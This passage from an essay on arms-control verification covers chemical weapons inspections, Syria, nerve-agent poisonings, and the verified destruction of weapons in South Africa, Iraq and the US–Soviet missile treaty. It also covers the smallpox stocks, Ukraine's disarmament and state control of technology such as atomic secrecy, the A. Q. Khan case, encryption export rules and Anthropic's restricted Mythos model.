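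The industry's support was valuable, but the convention placed a fairly light burden on companies. They had to accept paperwork and occasional inspections, and did not have to give up any product they wanted to sell. The "pause button" that Al Ramiah and colleagues model partly on the convention would be a much heavier burden on AI companies, because it would stop them from making their most advanced product.

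### What the trial inspections taught

From 1988 many governments held trial inspections at chemical plants in their own countries. They found that experienced inspectors could usually satisfy themselves by looking at equipment and checking selected records, without learning the details of a process. Plants that often changed products were harder to check. Companies worried most about samples, which is one reason to analyse them on site and limit what the results reveal.

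Military sites were a separate problem. In 1984 the United States proposed that inspectors be able to go anywhere at short notice, and that the host have no right to refuse. When the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, American and British officials had to consider foreign inspectors entering their own secret sites. Britain tested such inspections at some of its most sensitive bases and found that a host could show there were no chemical weapons while still hiding much of what was secret there.

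This became managed access, which allows the host to remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, limit chemical analysis to substances relevant to the treaty, and have inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening all of them. If the host keeps something closed, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not hiding a violation. Managed access works best when the forbidden item is large or leaves traces, and would be much less useful if the violation and the legitimate secret were the same thing.

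Companies also need to trust the OPCW with the information it holds in The Hague. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements, and the organisation classifies documents by sensitivity. A special commission settles disputes over leaks. OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) describes the aim as disclosing enough to demonstrate compliance while protecting the rest.

### How a treaty between states binds a company

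The treaty binds only governments, so each member has to pass laws that apply its bans to people and firms, with criminal penalties. India's law, which Indian Kanoon reproduces, sets up a National Authority and defines who counts as an OPCW inspector. In the United States, companies send their declarations to the Commerce Department. If a company refuses to let inspectors in, officials can ask a judge for a warrant.

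Congress also weakened the treaty when writing it into American law. The law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, a right the treaty does not give its members, and it bars samples from leaving the country for analysis. Other governments could reasonably ask why they should be more open than the United States.

Prosecutors can also apply national laws more broadly than legislators intended. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman, spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the chemical weapons law. In 2014 the Supreme Court threw out her conviction, ruling that Congress had not meant the law to cover an ordinary local crime.

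### The inspection that no state has requested

Routine inspections cover only declared sites, but any member can ask the OPCW to carry out a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, including private property. *Clarification procedures; challenge inspection requests pursuant to Article IX of the Convention*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, sets out this rule for American firms. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

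The accused country gets as little as 12 hours' warning before the team lands. It must take the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them inside within 108 hours, under managed access. In the meantime, the inspectors can watch the exits and check vehicles that leave. The country could move some drums in four and a half days, but it may not be able to remove every chemical trace.

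No member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and none has been publicly reported since. FDD's *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), a memo from a hawkish Washington think tank, notes that the United States, Israel and several allies believe Iran, a treaty member, has long had a secret chemical weapons programme. Iran has denied such accusations, yet the United States has never used its right to have inspectors check them.

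Governments have several reasons not to request an inspection. They may have to reveal how they know about a site. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused country can claim innocence and may demand an inspection in return. No government has made a request in nearly thirty years, so the first would be a serious diplomatic event, which makes each government less willing to make it.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested such an inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria after a chemical attack at Douma. A request would have been legal, and a refusal would have been damaging evidence against Syria. But the Syrian government had been deceiving inspectors for years, so an inspection that found nothing might have protected it.

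States have preferred less formal missions. The OPCW has sent teams to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Britain, Germany and Ukraine to deal with the use or threatened use of chemical weapons. These missions have been useful, but most followed an attack or a request from the host country, so they are a poor substitute for the power to inspect a suspicious building before chemical weapons are used.

### The shortage of money

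In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Before the pandemic it did 241 a year. It planned 210 for 2026 and a return to 241 in 2027. The Indian delegation to the OPCW had pressed for that return in *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025). Several thousand plants in the fourth group are open to inspection, so at 130 visits a year an average plant might wait decades for one. Schedule 2 plants are inspected much more often. The treaty also caps combined visits to Schedule 3 and fourth-group plants at 20 a year in any one country, however large its industry.

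OPCW members approved a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). At the time, 32 members were behind on their payments. A year later, a quarter of the budget was missing, largely because the United States had not paid in full (Deutsch, 2026). The new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December to take stock.

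### Syria

In August 2013, before Syria had joined the treaty, its army fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin at Ghouta, near Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes, then worked out a deal with Russia under which Syria joined the treaty and agreed to hand over its chemical weapons. By 2014 the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared, but President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons until late in the war (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*).

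Many of these attacks used chlorine, which Syria could legally keep for purifying water. Others used sarin that it was supposed to have given up. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government, and in November Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The following June, OPCW members voted to let the organization itself identify who was responsible for attacks in Syria. Its investigators have since reported on seven incidents. In the latest report, from January 2026, they found that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a cylinder on Kafr Zeita in 2016 and injured 35 people.

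Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, eight years after it joined, which was a mild penalty for gassing civilians. al-bab's *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes a dilemma* (2020) points out that the treaty assumes countries that sign it are likely to comply, and so has no real means of enforcement. Members can refer a serious case to the UN Security Council, where Russia could protect Assad.

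The inspectors did notice that Syria was lying. From 2014 onwards they identified 26 problems with its declarations, some involving large quantities of chemical agent, and had resolved only seven by March 2026. They could not get further while Assad was in power. Rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors back.

Even with a cooperative host, the work has been difficult. More than 100 places may have been involved in the old programme. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders that might count as chemical weapons, but the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them in December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. Inspectors found parts there that may have come from the cylinders. The government opened an investigation.

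The inspectors made a much bigger discovery in May, when they found undeclared chemical munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). By then Syria had handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. Britain called the find further proof that Assad had deceived other countries, while Russia questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame. OPCW members restored Syria's voting rights in July, as Euronews reported in *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such work in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

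After more than a decade of obstruction, Syria has a government that will let inspectors in, but the money shortage now threatens their work. Deutsch reported that the OPCW might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions there, and Koblentz warned in October that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

### Nerve agents as murder weapons

In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed with his daughter in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died in July after contact with a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. Russia had finished destroying its declared stockpile under OPCW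 supervision less than six months before the attack.

Novichoks were not on the schedules, although the chemist Vil Mirzayanov had revealed the Soviet programme in 1992. In November 2019 members agreed to add several groups of these and related agents to Schedule 1, their first change to the lists. It took effect in June 2020. Two months later someone poisoned Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, with a Novichok that was still not listed.

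Navalny survived the first poisoning but died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that he had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Fernando Arias, the OPCW's director-general at the time, replied that the convention banned this use of a poison, whether it came from a frog or a laboratory. The general purpose criterion covered both poisonings of Navalny, even though the schedules were out of date.

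It did not stop either of them. Inspecting factories cannot prevent a government from making a few grams of poison in a secret laboratory, and the treaty gives the OPCW little power afterwards. The OPCW's mandate to identify attackers covers only Syria. In Ukraine, its experts have confirmed several times that samples from the battlefield contained CS, a tear gas that the treaty allows police to use but bans as a method of warfare. They cannot set up their own investigation to identify who used it unless the treaty's members make a new decision.

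### Did the treaty work, or were the weapons not worth keeping?

Sceptics think the ban succeeded because the great powers no longer wanted these weapons. Gas depends on the weather, and trained troops with masks and suits can survive it. It caused roughly 1% of military deaths in the First World War. The United States had nuclear weapons and increasingly accurate conventional ones. In 1985, years before the treaty, Congress ordered the destruction of most of the country's ageing chemical stockpile. North Korea, which may value its chemical weapons more, never joined the treaty.

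This explains a lot, but not everything. Chemical weapons work well against people without protection, as Iraq showed when it used them against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s. Many countries had reason to want them, especially if a neighbour had them. India promised Pakistan in 1992 that it would never acquire chemical weapons. In 1997, after joining the convention, it admitted that it had more than 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, which it then destroyed under inspection. Without inspectors, India would have had less reason to admit to the stockpile, and Pakistan would have had less reason to believe it was gone.

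Assad also behaved differently after joining the treaty. He denied his attacks, hid his remaining weapons and often used chlorine, which is less deadly than sarin. He probably gave up most of the arsenal more because of the threat of American bombing than out of respect for the treaty. Still, the treaty gave him a way to surrender the weapons, and trained inspectors were ready to receive them.

The evidence that factory inspections work is weaker. No routine visit to a commercial plant is publicly known to have exposed a weapons programme. The visits may have deterred governments from using private companies as cover, or governments that cheated may have done so elsewhere. Syria ran its programme through military bases and state laboratories, where routine industry inspectors had no reason to go.

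## Destroying weapons and proving that they are gone

The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires members to destroy the weapons they already have. Verifying this is different from checking factories for things that should not be there, because inspectors have to establish that the weapons no longer exist and that nobody has kept a few back.

Proving that a country has destroyed its weapons requires a complete inventory, because nobody can tell whether a government has destroyed everything without knowing how much it had. The destruction must be hard to reverse, and outsiders must either watch it or be able to reconstruct it from records and remains. Something must also stop the owner from building the weapons again. Forden (2022), a researcher at the American weapons laboratory Sandia, says in the talk *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* that the final judgment is mostly political.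 Governments ask whether a country's leaders have really decided to give the weapons up, and technical evidence can at best support their judgment.

| Case | Outside witnesses | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa's bombs, by 1991 | None | South Africa kept the uranium |
| Iraq's hidden weapons, 1991 | None | Iraq kept its scientists |
| US and Soviet missiles, 1988–91 | The other side's inspectors | Both sides kept the warheads and could build new missiles |
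| Declared chemical stocks, to 2023 | OPCW inspectors | Many chemical industries could make more |
| Official smallpox stocks | Not yet destroyed | A laboratory could rebuild the virus from DNA |

### South Africa's missing bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six finished bombs and parts of a seventh. Its government took them apart in secret, joined the NPT in July 1991 and said nothing about them for almost two years. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who carried out the weapons part of the IAEA's investigation, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that the government had also destroyed most of the weapons programme's records by the time it invited inspectors to investigate the programme.

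The inspectors' best evidence was the uranium. In September 1991 South Africa declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium. It did not have to explain what the uranium was for, and did not. The IAEA checked whether the declaration was complete. A year later it reported "apparent discrepancies" between the uranium-235 that had gone into two enrichment plants and the amount it could account for, as Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, recounts in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk admitted that the country had built bombs.

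The admission gave inspectors a second way to check the figures. They could estimate from records how much highly enriched uranium the pilot plant had made and compare this with the declared stock. They could also check whether the remaining bomb components matched the number of bombs and the amount of uranium in them, so a false account would have had to pass both checks. But they could not trace all the nuclear material in the country, because too much uranium was stuck inside the enrichment equipment, which used a method few outsiders understood. They therefore concentrated on what the enrichment plant had produced.

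In September 1993 the IAEA concluded that its findings were "consistent with" South Africa's account and that it had "no indication" of surviving weapons components. Forden points out that this is well short of certainty. Inspectors measured the last drum of low-enriched uranium in 2011, long after other governments had accepted that the bombs were gone. Forden also mentions that the UN lifted sanctions on South Africa in October 1993, but this is weak evidence of how convincing the nuclear findings were, because the sanctions were a response to apartheid.

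South Africa was easy to believe because it was changing its whole political system and had invited the inspectors in. It offered access to every site linked to the weapons programme, withholding only its foreign suppliers and its military delivery systems. Kelley estimates that the fieldwork on the weapons themselves took about 30 person-days. Although South Africa had destroyed its bombs, other governments trusted it enough to let it keep hundreds of kilograms of weapons-usable uranium, the hardest ingredient to make, under safeguards. South Africa also ended its chemical and biological weapons programmes, but no international body verified either, according to *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*.

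### Iraq's unrecorded destruction

Iraq also destroyed weapons in secret, but it was a defeated country that had already lied to inspectors. Security Council resolution 687, passed in April 1991 after the Gulf War, required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles "under international supervision", according to a UN report on the inspections. The Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, to supervise this, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme.

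Iraq declared 48 working missiles to UNSCOM and kept back another 85. It declared no biological weapons, though it had them. In the summer of 1991 it blew up, melted down or buried much of what it had hidden, and admitted this only in March 1992. In a later letter, Iraq admitted that the destruction was "carried out entirely unrecorded" and explained that nobody had expected to have to prove it (quoted in UNSCOM's account, reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2008).

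Inspectors could still dig up fragments and count them, but Iraq had moved pieces between sites and planted others. It said it had destroyed 15 missile warheads at Nibai on 9 July 1991 and produced a supporting document, but an aerial photograph from that day showed no warheads there and no sign of destruction. Iraq also gave a false date for blowing up some missile launchers and coached its staff to repeat it for six years. Some of its other claims turned out to be true, but by then UNSCOM had little reason to accept any of them without evidence.

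Even an honest Iraqi government would have had trouble accounting for its chemical weapons, because it had used most of them in the war with Iran. Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of an agent, reports firing 700 tonnes in a war and destroys 300 in front of inspectors. If the figure for what it fired is wrong by 5%, 35 tonnes could be missing, however carefully the inspectors watched the destruction. Iraq said it had destroyed the records that might have reduced the error.

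The supervised destruction went much better. From 1992 to 1994 Iraqi workers burned mustard gas in an incinerator they had built from old weapons-plant equipment, and broke down nerve agents with water. More than 100 experts from 25 countries took turns supervising them. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), written by the commission that replaced UNSCOM, calls this the first destruction of chemical weapons under an international organisation. It also warns that when a country destroys or hides its records, the resulting doubts "may never be resolved satisfactorily".

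Inspectors can also destroy evidence. The IAEA's team feared that Iraq would expel them, so they wrecked centrifuges and blew up buildings before anyone had studied them properly. When inspectors later asked what one building had been for, the Iraqis replied that "you must have known if you blew it up". Kelley, who helped run the team, concludes that inspectors should examine things thoroughly before destroying them. He also criticises UNSCOM for letting some missile inspectors plant listening equipment that had nothing to do with their job. This gave Iraq a real grievance and damaged UNSCOM beyond repair.

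The inspectors left in 1998 and returned in late 2002. That December, Iraq submitted a declaration of 11,807 pages, according to the Arms Control Association's *Designing Denuclearization Regimes*. The declaration left the old questions unresolved, and UNMOVIC sorted them into 29 groups. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, mainly on the grounds that Iraq possessed prohibited weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had given them up in 1991, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded* (2004).

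Many people think Saddam Hussein deliberately left it unclear whether Iraq still had banned weapons, to frighten Iran and his enemies at home. The Survey Group's findings, under headings such as *Regime Strategic Intent*, give this some support: he wanted to look militarily strong and hoped to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. Kelley disagrees strongly, saying that in 2002 and 2003 Iraqi officials insisted there was no nuclear programme and did everything they could to prove it. Both accounts can be right, since Iraq was far more obstructive in the early 1990s than on the eve of the war, and officials could have cooperated with inspectors while Saddam still hoped to rebuild his weapons later.

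Better records would have weakened the case for invading Iraq, especially on chemical and biological weapons, but they might not have prevented the invasion. Inspectors knew the nuclear programme best, yet the US government accused Iraq of reviving that too, saying it was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges. Inspectors went through the importer's files and found that the tubes were for rockets. The invasion went ahead anyway, and by then some of the people judging the evidence had stopped looking for reasons to be reassured.

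### Destroying weapons in front of witnesses

The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other much less than the inspectors in South Africa trusted that country. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987, they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and each insisted on watching the other do it.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union first exchanged lists of their missiles and launchers and where each was kept, and sent inspectors to count them. Crews then blew up the missiles, sawed them in half or burned out their rocket motors while the other side's inspectors watched. The Soviets destroyed 72 by launching them. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspectors also stayed for years outside one missile plant in each country to check that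 it was not making more. Missiles suit this kind of treaty because they are large, are made in factories and cannot be mistaken for civilian products.

The treaty did not require either side to destroy its warheads. Each could remove them before destroying the missile and reuse the material. In his 2002 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Foreign Relations*, former US senator Sam Nunn said that no earlier arms treaty had required the destruction of warheads, and that the new American-Russian treaty did not either. Verifying their destruction is difficult partly because a close look at a warhead can reveal how to build one. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on machines that would measure secret nuclear material and show an inspector only whether it passed the test. Although they declared the project a success, nobody ever used the system.

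Only the treaty prevented the two countries from building such missiles again. The United States accused Russia of violating it with a new missile, which Russia denied, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. Sixteen days later, it tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a kind the treaty had banned. Destroying the missiles was still worthwhile, since it removed a whole class of weapons from Europe for about three decades.

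Chemical weapons took much longer to destroy than missiles. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires destruction to be essentially irreversible, and forbids the old methods of sea dumping, burial and open-pit burning. OPCW inspectors stayed on site while the destruction plants were operating. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. Together they held nearly all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes declared worldwide.

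The Chemical Weapons Convention gave members until 2007, ten years after it took effect, to destroy their chemical weapons, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023. The American programme cost roughly $40 billion, against a 1985 estimate of about $2 billion. Many of the shells and rockets were old, and some leaked. Workers had to separate poison from explosives, and people living near the sites objected to incinerators. In Colorado and Kentucky the government switched to breaking the agents down chemically, which meant designing new plants. After the last rocket was destroyed, the OPCW still had to monitor the closure of both plants and the disposal of their waste (OPCW, 2023).

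Other members complained about the delays but did not treat them as cheating, because they could see the stocks shrinking. Iraq, by contrast, had destroyed its hidden weapons within months and spent the next twelve years under suspicion.

The OPCW can confirm the destruction only of weapons that governments have declared. When it announced that the world's declared stocks were gone, This Is Beirut noted that some states probably had secret reserves, and Syria's undeclared rockets turned up nearly three years later. The declared total also leaves out shells that the Japanese army abandoned in China in 1945, which crews are still digging up.

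### The smallpox virus

Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980, and laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or gave them up. The two remaining official stocks are at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at Vector in Siberia, an institute that once worked on smallpox for the Soviet weapons programme.

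The WHO has been discussing whether to destroy the remaining stocks of smallpox virus since 1986, according to Dawn. It first planned to destroy them by 1993. The World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member countries make decisions, later set a date of 1999 and then postponed it to 2002. In 2002 the assembly allowed research on the virus to continue with no fixed end. In 2011 the United States wanted to keep the virus for at least five more years, and the assembly postponed the decision again, The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox* reported. The assembly could not agree on a date in 2014 either.

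The United States and Russia say that scientists need to keep the live virus to test new drugs, vaccines and diagnostic kits, in case someone has a secret stock. The research has produced results. American regulators approved the first smallpox drug in 2018, and doctors have since used smallpox vaccines against mpox, a related disease.

Countries that want the virus destroyed point out that most people alive today have no immunity and that laboratories have accidents. The last person to die of smallpox, in 1978, was a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. These countries also argue that vaccines already exist, that scientists have sequenced the virus's full genome, and that researchers will always be able to propose another useful experiment. Some resent that two nuclear powers have appointed themselves keepers of a virus that mostly killed people in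 poorer countries.

Keeping a reliable inventory of something so small is very hard. In July 2014 a government scientist clearing out a storeroom in Bethesda, Maryland, found six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s. At least two still contained live virus. The United States had told the WHO in good faith that its only stock was in Atlanta.

In January 2018 David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is not known to make people seriously ill, from DNA fragments bought from a commercial supplier for about $100,000. They wanted to develop a better vaccine, but critics said they had shown others how to bring back smallpox, and asked why a journal had published the work. Evans replied that experts already knew it was possible. Many DNA suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences, and WHO rules forbid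 laboratories other than the two authorized repositories to hold more than a fifth of the smallpox genome, but such rules only help if governments and companies enforce them.

The experiment weakened both sides' arguments. If a skilled laboratory can rebuild the virus, destroying the two stocks will not remove the threat for good. But scientists could then also recreate the virus in an emergency, so there is less reason to keep it. Destroying the stocks would still remove two places from which the virus could escape or be stolen, though that is a smaller benefit than supporters of destruction once hoped for.

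The WHO's Executive Board last discussed the question before an assembly in January 2024. It took note of a report on the stocks, and members asked for regular inspections of both laboratories, according to *Smallpox eradication*, notes by the health campaign group PHM. The assembly has not publicly set a new date for destruction. In January 2025 the United States gave a year's notice that it would leave the WHO, so it is less clear what authority the organisation will have over the stock in Atlanta.

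### Can a weapon be uninvented?

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the atomic bomb could be partly uninvented. Books and blueprints contain only some of what a weapons designer knows. The rest is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people pick up by doing the work alongside those who already know how. If nobody designs, builds or tests bombs for long enough, the experts will retire and die, and a later generation would have to relearn much of what they knew.

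They interviewed American bomb designers, who said they relied heavily on experience to judge whether a design change would matter. They also noted that the Soviet Union needed four years after Hiroshima to test a copy of the American plutonium bomb, even though its spies had obtained a detailed description. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos needed several years to build a bomb at home. If the written information had been enough, both countries should have been much faster.

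A later American case supports this argument. In the 2000s the United States wanted to refurbish an old warhead and found that it could no longer make one of its materials, code-named Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process, and most of the staff had gone. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old method, but the product did not work properly. They eventually discovered that the original material had depended on an impurity that nobody had known was important.

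But they did discover it within a few years. Relearning is easier than inventing because people know the thing can be done. The skill may also matter less for a crude bomb than for a compact modern warhead. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources, and in under three years they produced a design that experts thought would work. They did not have to build it or make the fissile material. Computer files can also preserve much of what was once lost with the person who knew it, though not the feel for when something has gone wrong.

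The bigger practical problem is that governments seldom stop weapons work for long enough to lose the skill. The UN allowed Iraq to keep missiles with a range of up to 150 km, which kept its engineers employed and its factories running. The Iraq Survey Group later found Iraqi designs for missiles that could fly 400 to 1,000 km. MacKenzie and Spinardi are probably right that lost skills would add years to a new weapons programme. That delay would be useful if inspectors were looking for the programme, but the skills would be lost only after decades of not building weapons.

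### What Ukraine gave up

A government that gives up a weapon also has to consider what happens if others later break their promises. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world, including about 1,900 long-range warheads. Belarus and Kazakhstan also had warheads. All three agreed to send them to Russia, and the last ones left Ukraine in 1996. Russia later diluted uranium from thousands of dismantled Soviet warheads and sold it to the United States as fuel for power stations.

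Ukrainian leaders worried about Russia and asked the United States for a binding security guarantee. American officials refused because a guarantee might have obliged the country to fight. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia instead gave Ukraine "assurances" that they would respect its borders and not use force against it. They also promised to go to the Security Council if anyone threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but Russia has a veto there. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

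Högklint (2025), in *The Four (not so noble) Truths about Nuclear Governance*, concludes that assurances do not protect a country that disarms and that nuclear weapons are the only sure protection. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second goes too far, since Russia's nuclear weapons did not stop Ukrainian troops from invading part of Russia in August 2024.

It is also unclear how much protection Ukraine could have got from the arsenal. Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine had the scientists and industry to take control of the warheads eventually, and perhaps to maintain them, but Högklint himself describes the pressure against trying. Ukraine would have become an outcast just when it needed loans and recognition, and Russia might have attacked before the weapons were usable. So Ukraine gave up only a chance of becoming a nuclear power, since it had no working deterrent. That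 chance was still valuable, and Ukraine had reason to want more than a promise in return.

Governments also cite Libya. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO bombed his forces in support of the rebels who killed him. North Korean officials said that year that Libya had been wrong to disarm. Kelley, who also inspected Libya, objects that Gaddafi had little to give up: boxes of centrifuge parts, and bomb drawings that his scientists said they had never studied. Gaddafi would almost certainly not have had a weapon by 2011. North Korea's leaders still see his death as a warning against disarming, and anyone asking them to disarm has to offer something they would trust more than the assurances Ukraine received.

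## State control of technology held by a private firm

In most of the earlier cases, governments owned the weapons and had to agree among themselves to give them up. A government worried about a technology held by a domestic company has simpler options than a treaty. It can take the technology over, declare it secret, license it or forbid its sale to foreigners. The United States has tried all of these, and in June 2026 it forbade the sale of two AI models to foreigners.

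### The government as sole owner: the Atomic Energy Acts

While American diplomats were proposing international ownership of atomic energy, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of all fissile material in the country and almost all the plants that could make it. Private firms could still mine uranium, but needed a licence to sell the ore. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons. The Act cancelled existing patents of that kind and promised their owners compensation.

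A document normally becomes secret when an official decides that it should be. Under the Act, "restricted data" was secret as soon as it existed, even if a private citizen had worked it out alone, and it stayed secret until the commission released it. This category, which lawyers call "born secret", included information on nuclear power as well as weapons.

Companies still did most of the work, as contractors. General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford and Union Carbide ran the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge. The government paid their costs and owned the plants and the product. By the early 1950s, American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, and Britain and the Soviet Union were planning theirs. A second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, let private firms own reactors under licence and see the secret information they needed. The government kept ownership of the fuel and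 leased it to them until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964.

The born-secret rule still applied after the government's monopoly ended. Around 1970 a Michigan company, KMS Industries, began its own research on using lasers to produce nuclear fusion. The commission treated the company's calculations as restricted data and at first told it to stop. In 1971 the commission let KMS continue at the company's own expense, under a contract that bound it to the government's secrecy rules.

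The rule has had one serious test in court. In March 1979 the government asked a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together from interviews and unclassified sources. Officials gave the judge evidence, some of it in secret, and he blocked the article. Six months later a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

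Secrecy was much easier to enforce when the government also controlled a physical material such as plutonium, which a company could not buy even if it knew how to build a bomb.

### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs

In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in Amsterdam with FDO, an engineering laboratory owned by a private Dutch company. FDO was a contractor for Urenco, which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up to enrich uranium with centrifuges. The centrifuge designs were secret, but security at FDO was lax. In late 1974 Khan spent 16 days at the Urenco plant in Almelo, helping to translate German centrifuge documents into Dutch. A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious and warned his superiors, who did little.

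Khan returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and a list of the companies that made the parts. The list was probably as useful as the designs, because export controls at the time covered complete centrifuges better than their components, and Pakistan could buy much of what it needed from European firms. The country was making highly enriched uranium by the mid-1980s and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, including the boxes of parts that Libya gave up.

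The Dutch state did no better than the contractor. Ruud Lubbers, the economics minister when Khan left, said in 2005 that the authorities had suspected Khan but that the CIA had asked them to leave him alone so that it could watch him. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of trying to obtain more secrets, but an appeal court threw out the verdict because the summons had not been properly served.

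Even so, Pakistan needed years of engineering and a great deal of government money to use the stolen designs to enrich uranium for a bomb. Other countries had time to intervene but mostly did not.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and producing the software requires no rare material or large plant. In the early 1990s American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed a State Department licence to export it. The government restricted exports so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign communications.

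Each additional bit in an encryption key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try. A 40-bit key, roughly the longest that companies could export without much trouble, has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, far too many for any ordinary computer to search. Because of the export restrictions, Netscape made one version of its web browser for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, cracked a message from the weaker version in eight days with about 120 computers.

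The controls did little to stop anyone determined to get strong encryption. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave away a program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators pursued him for three years and closed the case without charges. His supporters published the code as printed books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the software. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted about 800 encryption products made in 35 other countries.

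Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. A district court and then an appeals panel agreed that computer code could be speech protected by the Constitution, but the appeals court decided to rehear the case. The government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000, before any rehearing.

The policy kept weak encryption in everyday use for much of the decade, which presumably helped the intelligence agencies. But the rule, which was meant for foreigners, also made Americans less safe. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make many websites use the old export-grade keys.

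### Project Glasswing and the Mythos models

Anthropic launched its first Mythos model in April 2026. The model was very good at finding software flaws, which attackers can use to break into computers. The company judged it too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems before hackers had anything similar, as Albergotti recounts in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026). Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. In early June the company added about 150 organisations to it, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*.

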